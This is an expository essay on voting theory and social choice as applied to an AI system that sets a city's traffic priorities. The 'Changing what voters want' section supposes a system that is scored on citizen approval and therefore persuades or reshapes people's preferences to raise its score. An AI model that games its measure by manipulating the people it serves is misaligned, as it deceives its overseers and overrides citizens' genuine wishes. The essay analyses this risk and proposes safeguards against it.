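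This method fails under the single transferable vote (STV), because a change lower down the ballot can alter the order in which options are eliminated. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that finding out whether one voter can make a given option win under STV is NP-complete, even with only one place to fill. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

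The difficulty can come from blocs of votes. The next example applies a proof from Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* to the city. Suppose district councils choose the priority, and each council must cast all its votes the same way. So far, 29 votes rank J, C, S; 20 rank S, J, C; and 20 rank C, S, J. Four more councils, with 8, 6, 4 and 2 votes, want clean air to win.

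If all four councils put clean air first, it leads with 40 votes, but the count eliminates safety, whose ballots pass to short journeys, and short journeys win by 49 to 40. To eliminate short journeys first, the councils must lift both safety and clean air to 30 votes by dividing their own 20 votes in half, with 8 and 2 on one side and 6 and 4 on the other. This is easy with four councils but may not be with hundreds, because dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals is an NP-complete problem.

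But this protects real elections only weakly, because NP-completeness describes the hardest cases as the problem grows. The voter in the city's third election had six possible rankings to try. With ten options there are more than 3.6 million, but she needn't try them all. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, give an algorithm that follows the count round by round and considers two cases only when her vote could save the option about to be eliminated. Once she saves an option, her ballot stays with it until it is eliminated, which keeps the number of cases small. The work grows roughly as 1.62<sup>m</sup> for *m* options, which is about 123 for ten options.

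Walsh (2009), in *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote*, tested an improved program for finding a ballot that would elect a chosen option. He ran it on millions of simulated elections with up to 128 options. Some used random ballots, while others drew on real votes, including those of ten teams of scientists choosing a path for a NASA spacecraft. In every election the program either found such a ballot or proved that none existed, usually within seconds and always within a few minutes. For 128 options the theoretical limit on the work exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> steps, but with random ballots the work grew by less than 1 per cent for each option added.

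A cleverer rule probably won't help much either. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that no voting rule can make manipulation hard in most cases if its votes can be counted quickly and two natural properties usually hold. The first is that the manipulators can choose between exactly two winners. The second is that, if they can elect either of two options, ranking one first and the other last doesn't elect the one ranked last. When both properties hold, the manipulators can find a lie that works by trying a few obvious ballots.

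Large electorates and ignorance of other people's votes probably give better protection. Walsh found that one voter could seldom change the result when many others voted. Conitzer and colleagues show that uncertainty about other people's ballots can make it hard for even a single voter to work out how to manipulate the result. But holding a vote every week would weaken this second protection, since last week's ballots would be a good forecast of this week's.

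### When software chooses the ballots

Conitzer and colleagues expect manipulation to become a bigger problem when software votes. Once an expert has written a strategic voting program, anyone can copy it, even without understanding strategy. Software can also search for useful lies faster than a person can. And software that votes anonymously may be more likely to vote strategically, since no neighbour will notice a vote that contradicts the voter's known opinions.

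Software can also coordinate votes. The difficulty Conitzer and Sandholm found for blocs depends on each council casting all its votes the same way, but a company whose software votes for 20 separate people can give any ten of them one ballot and the other ten another. With few options and equal votes, the company can easily find the best combination if it knows how everyone else will vote. In the city's third election, a program serving all 31 supporters of safety would need to change only one ballot.

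If everybody used equally good software, unsophisticated voters would no longer be at a disadvantage. But the programs would have to predict one another, and ballots would become an even less reliable record of what people want. Whoever had the best predictions would have the most influence.

The city could instead build the strategy into the rule by asking everyone for an honest ranking and having official software work out the strategic ballots for them. This relies on what economists call the revelation principle. Conitzer and Walsh explain that if strategic voting under some rule settles into a good outcome, another rule can produce the same outcome from honest reports. But honesty is then best only on average, given what each voter believes about the others. A voter who learned the others' actual ballots might still gain by lying, so Gibbard's theorem still applies.

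### Strategyproof rules and their price

Voters never gain by lying when a majority vote decides between two outcomes. The same is true with more outcomes if preferences are single-peaked and the city takes the median. The five residents who wanted pedestrian phases of 10, 15, 20, 40 and 60 seconds would get 20, and the resident who wants 60 can't raise the median by asking for 600. If the city took the average instead, honest answers would give 29 seconds, and she could raise that to exactly 60 by asking for 215.

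The median rule works only if voters' preferences are single-peaked. Officials could reject any ballot that isn't single-peaked, but Conitzer and Walsh note that voters with other preferences would then have to lie to vote at all.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked whether a lottery could help prevent manipulation. Under random dictatorship, officials draw one ballot at random and its first choice wins. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, so voters have no reason to put anything but their favourite first. In the third vote, short journeys would have a 39 per cent chance of winning, safety 31 and clean air 30. Officials could instead draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them, which is also strategyproof. Majorities cycle on these ballots, so each aim would have a one-in-three chance.

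Gibbard proved that every strategyproof lottery based on strict rankings is a mixture of schemes in which either one voter has all the influence or only two fixed options can win. If the lottery must also never choose an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative, only mixtures of dictatorships remain. The maximal lottery described earlier is not such a mixture. In its example, five of safety's supporters gained by falsely ranking clean air above safety, which raised the chances of both and reduced the chance of short journeys, their last choice.

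Gibbard thought all these schemes unattractive. Random dictatorship will never select priority for ambulances if everyone ranks it second. It also gives one eccentric among 100 citizens a 1 per cent chance of setting the whole city's priority, which in a weekly vote would happen about once every two years.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe a larger family of strategyproof rules for AI systems. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features, which for the city might be minutes saved, injuries prevented and exhaust avoided. Each resident reports her weights. Whenever the system must choose between two settings, it works out which one each resident would prefer and counts that as her vote. The system can combine the votes in any way, provided that extra support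 never hurts a setting and a unanimous choice always wins.

This method, called voting by issues, is strategyproof because only the direction of a resident's preference counts. If she exaggerates how much she hates exhaust, she either changes none of her votes or changes some of them to settings she likes less. The result doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem because the model restricts what people can want. In the model, a person's overall welfare is the average of what she gets from the separate choices. This excludes a resident who wants a longer crossing phase at one junction only if the next junction has a short one.

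Random dictatorship is a special case of voting by issues. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case it can lose almost all the welfare the city could have achieved. This can happen when most people slightly prefer a setting that would badly hurt a few. They also tested it on people's choices about kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where it lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare. But in the chatbot data, some people did worse than if the system had chosen answers at random.

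These guarantees depend on the list of features covering what matters to voters. If the list omits noise, a resident kept awake by lorries has no honest way to report what bothers her most, and she may gain by exaggerating her concern about exhaust.

### Misleading a machine that watches

People can also mislead a machine that learns from their behaviour. A commuter who wants more green time on her road might make extra trips along it so that the system overestimates demand. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that helps several people with different preferences. The people first do some work for themselves, which shows the machine what they value, and it then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. If people earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own work, they have no reason to mislead the machine.

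This is because pretending takes time and effort. If the commuter's extra trips waste ten minutes a week and would win her only four minutes of green time, she will drive as she normally would. If the system could save her an hour, pretending would be worthwhile. This protection is therefore weakest where a machine controls most of what people care about, as a system running a whole society might.

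### Changing the electorate or the options

People other than the voters can change a result too. Baum (2024) argues in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that work on AI and social choice has largely overlooked this. He uses "manipulation" for any action, wrong or not, that shifts society's combined values in the actor's favour. The city's third vote shows how small such an action can be.

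| Change | Final round |
|---|---|
| None | J beats S, 69 to 31 |
| Two of safety's supporters don't vote | C beats J, 59 to 39 |
| Officials leave safety off the ballot | C beats J, 61 to 39 |
| Officials leave short journeys off the ballot | S beats C, 70 to 30 |
| One of safety's supporters comes to prefer clean air | C beats J, 61 to 39 |

Baum's examples of reducing turnout include telling opponents the wrong polling day, refusing employees time off to vote, and the violence that white Americans used to keep black Americans from voting. The most extreme method is killing. He imagines one country that builds a powerful AI system to follow the values of everyone alive, and another that spends its money on weapons instead. The second country could then kill the first country's people, leaving the system with only the second country's values to follow. This would not break the system's rule,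 which counts only people who are alive.

Past killings also affect the result. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples tend to value non-human life and future generations more than other populations do. If there had been no genocide, these values would carry more weight in any worldwide count today.

Designers can manipulate a vote without breaking any rule, by choosing among defensible procedures once they know which result each would give. Outsiders can hack the system or deceive the people who build it. If copies of a program have votes, a single successful attack on the program could change all their votes.

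Baum concludes that designers need a standard from outside the vote to tell good manipulations, such as the campaign for women's suffrage, from bad ones, such as voter suppression. This is right, but it doesn't follow that they need a complete ethical theory. A city can forbid officials from turning away eligible voters or rewording the question after seeing a poll, and people who disagree about traffic can still support both rules.

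### Changing what voters want

The last change in the table is the hardest to police, because a safety supporter who now prefers clean air casts the same ballot as the one who lied. Someone counting the votes can't tell whether she lied, read a good report on exhaust or believed a false one. Baum regards ethics teaching and open debate as good ways to change people's values, and propaganda and forced assimilation as bad ones, but the person counting can't tell these apart either.

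AI systems are now very effective at changing people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their topics, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the final experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to Save the Children.

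The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. Giving to a children's charity is different from changing one's vote, and these were text conversations in an experiment, so the results don't show how much AI could sway a real electorate. But one person decided the result of the third vote. The comparison also suggests that limiting the speed and length of automated messages might reduce the advantage during a campaign, though the messages could still be false.

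A harder problem arises when the system that counts people's preferences can also change them. Suppose the traffic system can put either short journeys or clean air first, and its operators score it by how many citizens prefer the aim it chose. It now puts short journeys first, so on the third set of ballots it scores 39. Switching to clean air would raise the score to 61. Keeping short journeys and persuading 30 of the other 61 citizens would raise it to 69. A system that maximised this score would choose persuasion, and every later vote would show that it was doing what people wanted.

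A system can change what voters want without sending them any messages. If it speeds up the main roads for ten years, more families will buy cars and move further out, and many of them will then put short journey times first. A system that favoured buses would produce more people who want buses. In either case, most citizens would support the system's policy. They would be sincere and well informed, so neither strategyproof voting rules nor honest officials would solve the problem.

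The city can at least limit deliberate influence. It could score the system against preferences recorded before the system began running, and bar the software that runs the lights from campaigning about them. It could also keep the system's messages from a random group of residents and compare their opinions with everyone else's, which would show how far the messages had moved people. But preferences go out of date, and people who have lived with a policy may know more about it than they did before. Even with the comparison, someone still has to decide which group's preferences should count.

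## Should strong preferences count for more than weak ones?

A ranked ballot records which option a voter prefers but not how strongly. Suppose the city has narrowed its choice to two road plans, A and B, and somebody can measure how much each resident values each plan on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 100 residents, 51 value the plans almost equally. The other 49 live beside a road that A would widen.

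| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| To each of the 51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| To each of the 49 | 0 | 1 |
| Total for all 100 | 26.01 | 73.99 |

Plan A wins the vote by 51 to 49, although plan B is worth almost three times as much in total. May's theorem shows that majority rule is the only fair way to count these ballots, so a better counting method can't fix the result. The ballots don't record how strongly each voter prefers one plan to the other.

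### What a ranking can cost

The distortion of a voting rule is the worst-case ratio of the best option's total utility to that of the option the rule picks. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, credit the idea to Procaccia and Rosenschein. If each voter's utilities add up to 1, the distortion of a majority vote between two options is 3. The ratio approaches 3 when just over half the voters barely prefer the winner and everyone else gets all their utility from the loser.

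With more options, the loss can be much larger. If there are *m* options, the plurality winner is the first choice of at least 1/*m* of voters, each of whom values it at 1/*m* or more. Its total value is therefore at least 1/*m*² of the most any option could have. With ten options, the best one may be worth up to 100 times as much as the plurality winner. No voting rule without randomness can make this worst-case loss grow more slowly than the square of the number of options.

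Under the Borda count, there is no limit to how many times more valuable the best option can be than the winner. The same is true of Copeland's rule, which elects the option that wins the most head-to-head contests. On the earlier ballots, where everyone ranked ambulance priority second, it wins under both rules. But if each citizen cares only about her first choice, ambulance priority is worth nothing to anyone, while short journeys, which 36 citizens ranked first, are worth 36.

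Voters who rank ambulances second and place no value on them would be a strange reason to reject both rules. Alipour and Goyal instead apply the Boltzmann model described earlier, with β again measuring reliability. A voter whose utilities for two options differ by *d* ranks the better one higher with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−βd</sup>). If β is 5, the 51 citizens each vote for A only 52.5 per cent of the time, while the other 49 each vote for B 99.3 per cent of the time. On average B wins by 73 votes to 27, almost exactly in proportion to the two options' value. People who hardly care vote nearly at random, and in a large electorate their votes mostly cancel out.

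Under this model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a very large electorate, the distortion of both Borda and Copeland is at most β(1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>), however many options there are. For β = 5, this bound is about 5.1. The bound for maximal lotteries, the random draws described earlier, is half as large. Plurality can still do almost 49 times worse than the best choice when there are 100 options, and the loss under random dictatorship grows in proportion to the number of options.

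These guarantees are better, but they depend on people making more mistakes when their preferences are weak. Someone who hardly cares about a road plan but always votes with her party still adds a full vote to her party's side. The guarantees also weaken as β rises, because the more faithfully people report their rankings, the less can be learned from them about the strength of their preferences.

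### Harsanyi's theorem

Even if the city could measure utilities, it would need a reason to add them up. The economist John Harsanyi offered one in 1955, using a way of measuring utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed. A resident might rank safety first, clean air second and short journeys third. She can choose either clean air for certain or a lottery that gives safety with probability *p* and short journeys otherwise. If she is indifferent between the two when *p* is 0.7, clean air has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where short journeys are 0 and safety is 1. If her choices among lotteries meet certain consistency conditions, she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

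Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the theorem's three premises. Every individual's ranking of lotteries meets those conditions. The ranking for the group as a whole meets them too. And if a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and strictly better if it is strictly better for someone. The last premise is a version of the Pareto principle. The conclusion is that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

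W(x) = w<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub>(x) + w<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub>(x) + … + w<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>(x), with every weight above zero.

By the Pareto principle, two lotteries that give every person the same expected utility are equally good for the group, so the group's utility depends only on the individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries would give her, and the group's utility must likewise be the average of its two values. The function that takes individual utilities to group utility therefore preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

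Harsanyi's second premise, the one about the group, is open to doubt. Suppose the city can afford one safe crossing, and two districts need it equally. If both districts are weighted equally, giving the crossing to the northern district outright has the same expected total utility as tossing a coin for it. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer because it gives both districts a chance. Anyone who agrees must reject the premise, because it doesn't allow a group to prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results.

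### Comparing one person's strength with another's

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each resident should get. Utilities measured by lotteries have no natural unit, so multiplying all of one resident's utilities by ten changes none of her choices. Her weight must then be divided by ten to keep the city's decisions the same. Equal weight therefore has no definite meaning until someone has put the residents' utilities on a common scale.

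The totals for the two road plans depend on how the city scales residents' preferences. If it sets each resident's preferred plan at 1 and the other at 0, A totals 51 and B totals 49. The original figures of 0.51 and 0.49 relied on a common scale for all residents, which lotteries between A and B could not have revealed. With a third outcome, such as a month without buses, the city could measure how much each resident minds A compared with losing the buses. But to compare residents with each other, it would have to assume that losing the buses matters equally to all of them.

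Arrow refused to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. The economist Lionel Robbins had argued in 1932 that nobody can look into two minds to measure the difference. In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen argues that such comparisons are legitimate in the theory of voting. He judges voting by the total satisfaction it produces and concludes that strategic voting, usually seen as a defect, is beneficial.

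People compare strengths of feeling all the time, as when a nurse decides which patient is in more pain. Amartya Sen pointed out that rough comparisons like these are often enough. Plan B has the higher total if each of the 49 cares more than 51/49, or about 1.04, times as much as each of the 51. The city only needs to know that people facing a wider road outside their homes care noticeably more than people who can barely tell the plans apart, not that the true ratio is 50. When the groups' stakes are more alike, a small error in the comparison can change the result.

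Sen had a different objection to Harsanyi, which he and John Weymark developed. Lottery utilities describe how a person chooses under risk, but they may not measure how well her life goes. Suppose everyone's lottery utility is the square root of her well-being. One plan gives Ann 100 units of well-being and Ben none, while another gives them 36 each. Harsanyi's sum favours the second plan, because its total lottery utility is 12 against the first plan's 10. A utilitarian who wants the most well-being would choose the first, which produces 100 units in total against 72.

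*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls the doubt about what these numbers mean "the standard objection". Broome and Mathias Risse have defended Harsanyi against it, and in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepts that their defence rightly points to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. Greaves goes further and calls the whole dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". In her view, "well-being" did not refer to an exact quantity before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to supply one. That clears him of confusing two things, but the city still has to choose which numbers to use. If it uses lottery utilities, residents' attitudes to risk will affect how it divides benefits among them.

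Even with perfect measurements, there are alternatives to adding utilities. Halpern and colleagues compare a choice worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but multiplying the utilities favours the equal outcome, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Someone who prefers multiplication for this reason has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises.

### Values without a common scale

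Harsanyi also assumes that each person can rank every pair of outcomes. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin denied that values such as liberty, equality and mercy share any common measure. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies Berlin's claim to AI. A utility function puts all outcomes in a single order, so if Berlin is right, no such function can represent human values completely. On this view, there are no correct weights to find.

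Suppose a resident can't choose between keeping a street quiet for worshippers and opening it as a faster route for ambulances. If the two were exactly equal in value to her, making the route another ten seconds faster would lead her to choose it. If she is still undecided after that improvement, the two were not equal, and she has no exact rate at which to trade one for the other.

When values conflict, a system can keep every option that no other option beats on all of them. Spizzirri argues that this only delays the problem, because the system must eventually act, and then it has to use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a human every time. His example is content moderation, where free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy conflict.

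This is a good argument against claiming to have found the correct weights, but a weaker one against choosing any weights. A council that sets a crossing time trades delay against injury. It can give reasons for the figure and change it later, and it needn't decide again for every pedestrian. Berlin's view does imply that the figure is the council's decision, and that the engineers can't present it as something they measured in the voters.

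### When people also disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everybody agrees on how likely each outcome is. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem applies the same weights in every situation and fails if people use their own subjective probabilities. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what replaces the theorem when a machine acts over time for people with different beliefs.

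They look for Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative offers one person more, by her own estimate, without offering someone else less by his. They prove that at each step such a machine must choose the action that maximises

w<sub>1</sub> × P<sub>1</sub>(observations) × E<sub>1</sub>[U<sub>1</sub>] + w<sub>2</sub> × P<sub>2</sub>(observations) × E<sub>2</sub>[U<sub>2</sub>].

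Here w<sub>1</sub> is the first person's starting weight. P<sub>1</sub>(observations) is the probability, under her original beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far, given its past actions. E<sub>1</sub>[U<sub>1</sub>] is the utility she would now expect from the action. The second person's terms are defined the same way, and each additional person adds another term. The machine judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and its priorities shift towards whoever predicted the observations better. If everybody has the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

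Critch and Russell illustrate this with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it is green. The robot starts by weighting them equally, and the cake turns out to be red.

| Robot's action | Alice's part | Bob's part | Total |
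|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Half each | 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 9 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 1 | 10 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.5 | 1.5 |

Alice gets the whole cake, and Bob would have got it if it had been green. Beforehand, each is 90% sure of getting the cake and so expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, which is more than the 20 from sharing. No robot that gives their preferences fixed weights can offer both of them 27. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes the shift in the robot's priorities as settling a bet, so people who refuse to allow the shift are turning down a bet that both sides want.

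The shifts multiply over time. Suppose Ann and Ben start with equal weights in the city's traffic system. Each month, Ann thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that queues will shorten, and Ben thinks there is a 40 per cent chance. If queues shorten three months in a row, Ann will have given that outcome a probability of 0.8³ and Ben 0.4³, so her weight will be eight times his. The new weights apply to everything the system controls, including how much exhaust Ben breathes.

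### Would the losers keep the bargain?

Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob is about to get nothing, and he would prefer to share. Critch and Russell accept that their approach depends on people remaining willing to uphold the contract after the machine has shifted weight towards those who predicted better. A court can hold two companies to such a contract. It is harder to see why a citizen should accept losing most of her influence over public policy because she forecast traffic badly, and harder still to see why her children should, since they never agreed to the contract. If the losers can vote to reset the weights, everyone will foresee this and expect less from the bargain at the start.

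The city could set a minimum weight for each person, but this can remove the whole benefit of the bet. In the cake example, if neither person's weight may fall below 40 per cent of the total, the robot always divides the cake equally and each person expects 20 instead of 27.

That benefit is doubtful in any case, because Alice and Bob can't both be right to expect 27. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, the bet gives them 30 in total, while sharing gives them 40. They agree to the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. Economists call this spurious unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) argues that it can arise even between people who accept the same range of probabilities, if their tastes differ.

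A machine that refused to honour such agreements would behave differently. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes a result in which, under a weaker Pareto principle, the group's beliefs must be weighted averages of its members' beliefs. A robot that averaged Alice's and Bob's beliefs equally would put the chance of a red cake at 50 per cent. If it also gave their utilities equal, fixed weights, it would share the cake whatever its colour. This seems the better model for a public system, because citizens keep their say even when their forecasts are wrong.

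Critch and Russell considered a different case, in which two nations decide whether to share a powerful AI system or race to build their own. Each might join only if the deal looks good by its own forecasts, and the bets make it look better. But Pareto optimality alone doesn't make the deal fair, since a machine that serves one nation and ignores the other can be Pareto optimal. Critch adds that each side will compare the offer with what it could get alone and may exaggerate that alternative. The theorem also assumes that both sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so it doesn't cover disagreements that sharing evidence would resolve.

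### Asking people how much they care

The simplest way to record how strong preferences are is a score ballot, on which each voter grades every option, say from 0 to 1. If the citizens grade the two road plans honestly, B wins by 73.99 to 26.01. But the 51 who slightly prefer A can give it 1 and B 0, and A then wins by 51 to 49. If every voter exaggerates this way, a score ballot between two options gives the same result as a majority vote. Gibbard's theorem implies that no scoring system can completely remove the temptation to misreport.

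Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to measure welfare by a weighted sum of people's utilities. But their strategyproof method, voting by issues, discards the strength of people's preferences, which is needed to calculate that sum.

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl has promoted, lets people cast more votes on the issues they care about more. Each voter gets a budget of credits to spend across several issues, and casting *v* votes on one issue takes *v*² credits. The first vote takes one credit, the second three more, the third five more, and so on. A voter who cares three times as much about one issue as another will keep adding votes until the next one takes about three times as many credits, so she casts about three times as many votes on it. If every vote took one credit, she would do better to spend her whole budget on the issue where a vote was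 worth most to her.

Suppose 60 residents mildly support widening a road, and another 40, who live beside it, care three times as much about stopping it. Each supporter spends 4 credits on 2 votes, and each opponent spends 36 credits on 6 votes. The opponents win by 240 votes to 120, but they have fewer credits left for other issues.

Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting in 2019 to decide which spending bills to fund first. Each had 100 credits, and a bill on equal pay came top. The trial showed that politicians can use the method, but nobody had an independent measure of how much they cared about each bill to compare with their votes.

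Budgets discourage exaggeration but don't end it. A voter who expects her side to win easily will save her credits for a closer contest, so her votes partly reflect her forecast of the result. If people buy votes with money, wealth matters, because £100 for ten votes is trivial to one resident and a week's food to another. Equal budgets of credits avoid that, but they give everyone's preferences the same total weight, however much each person has at stake. A resident whose asthma makes traffic policy a matter of life and death gets no more credits than a neighbour who is mildly interested in everything.

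Collusion is a more serious weakness, because the same number of credits buys more votes when split across several accounts. One person who spends 100 credits on an issue casts ten votes, but if she controls ten accounts and spends 10 credits from each, she casts nearly 32. A city would therefore need to check identities strictly, and even that wouldn't stop ten real people from trading favours or letting the same company's software vote for them.

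Researchers can also learn how strongly people feel without giving them votes to spend. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person makes only one comparison between two options, a population in which nobody cares can look identical to one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can tell these populations apart, under certain assumptions about how utilities relate to the options' features. The time someone takes to answer can also indicate how strong their preference is, although voters who know the system is timing them can fake that too.

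## What goes wrong when every issue gets its own direct vote?

So far the city has asked its citizens for a single priority. It could instead hold a direct vote on each decision about its streets, in which citizens settle the issue themselves by voting yes or no. This looks safer, because with only two options majority rule meets May's conditions and nobody gains by lying. But the city then has to act on all the results together.

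Suppose three residents vote on a tram line, a cycle lane and a car park.

| Resident | Tram line | Cycle lane | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes |

All three projects pass by two votes to one, although no resident voted for all three. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that the winning combination can have fewer supporters than any other. With three questions and just 13 voters, it can be the only one of the eight possible combinations that nobody chose. A majority cycle is a special case. Majorities say yes to "J over S", "S over C" and "C over J", though no consistent voter would say yes to all three.

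In November 1990 Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions, and Brams and colleagues studied about 1.8 million of the ballots, all from Los Angeles County. Nobody there voted for the combination that won in the county, which is unsurprising because 28 yes-or-no questions allow more than 268 million combinations. The result on three propositions about borrowing for environmental projects is more telling. The county's voters approved two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6 per cent of them had chosen that combination. About 26 per cent had voted for all three and 25 per cent against all three.

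A package that is nobody's first choice may still be a good compromise. If all three projects are built, Ann, Ben and Cara each get their way on two of them. If they judge packages by the number of decisions they agree with, this package would beat every other in a majority vote. Separate ballots do more harm when the projects affect one another. Ann may want the cycle lane only if there is no car park beside it, but she can't express that on separate ballots.

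### A majority that loses on most issues

In 1976 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a case in which deciding each issue by majority vote doesn't even produce a good compromise. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) illustrates it with five voters.

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issues lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
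| 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

Every measure passes by three votes to two, yet three of the five voters lose on two of the three issues. If the city then held a vote on whether to keep or reverse the whole programme, those three would vote to reverse it.

In larger electorates the losing majority can include almost everyone. With 101 voters and 101 issues, each vote can have as many as 50 losers, for a total of 5,050 defeats, which is enough for 99 people to lose 51 times each. Each of them would also win 50 times, so the harm is slight, but nearly everyone could truthfully complain of losing most of the city's votes.

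Large majorities prevent this paradox. If more than half the voters lose on more than half the issues, then more than a quarter of all the votes must be on the losing side. So the paradox can't occur when the winning sides average at least three quarters of the vote. Baharav and colleagues credit this result to Wagner and extend it to issues of unequal importance. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) adds that the paradox can't occur if every two voters disagree on less than about 41 per cent of the issues. Real electorates don't guarantee such majorities or such agreement. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) analyses 48 Swiss federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, in which the winning share ranged from 50.4 to 84.1 per cent.

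### The case for direct votes

Electing representatives doesn't remove the problem. Suppose two parties compete for the five voters, one promising yes on all three issues and the other no. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each agree with the second party on two issues, so they elect it, although a majority opposes it on every issue. *The Ostrogorski paradox* (1989) discusses this possibility, which is named after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties. It is probably rare in this pure form. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* calculates that with three issues and a large electorate, its probability is always below 2 per cent.

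Direct votes also have a mathematical advantage over any other way of settling many issues. Fritsch (2022) points out in *The Price of Majority Support* that taking the majority's side on every issue matches the largest possible number of individual opinions. In Anscombe's example it matches nine of the 15 opinions, while the reverse programme, which three of the five voters prefer, matches only six. Baharav and colleagues also show that if everyone gives the issues the same weights, a programme can be unbeaten only if it takes the majority's side on every issue, because any other programme would lose to a version of itself with one unpopular decision reversed.

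Electing a representative, by contrast, means accepting a bundle of positions. Major and Preminger (2023), in *Democratising Democracy*, observe that a voter may agree with her representative on only a minority of issues, since there will always be far more issues than parties. Representatives also break promises and adopt policies that nobody voted on. If every party prefers to ignore a grievance, a vote that citizens can call themselves may be the only way to raise it. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, calls such votes institutional "safety valves".

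The case for direct votes is even stronger for an automated system. Engineers can learn almost nothing from a party's victory about what voters want at a particular junction, but they can carry out a vote to lengthen the crossing time there. When the issues are separate, a city that rejects direct votes needs a good reason to prefer someone else's judgment over the majority's.

### When one answer limits another

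The issues are often connected. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes an example from legal scholarship in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| Judge | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
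| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In what is called the discursive dilemma, a court voting on each issue can find that the defendant broke a valid contract and yet is not liable, even though each judge reasons correctly. In another of List and Pettit's cases, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. Yet all three oppose the sacrifice, because each rejects a different one of these claims.

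List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group must judge two unrelated propositions, P and Q, and also whether both are true. The group's judgments should be complete, so that it accepts either each proposition or its denial. They should be consistent, and they should include whatever follows from them. List and Pettit ask for a procedure that delivers this and meets three conditions:

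- *Universal domain.* The procedure can handle any combination of individual judgments, provided that each person's own judgments are complete, consistent and closed in the same way.
- *Anonymity.* The result stays the same if people swap their sets of judgments.
- *Systematicity.* The group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and in the same way for all of them.

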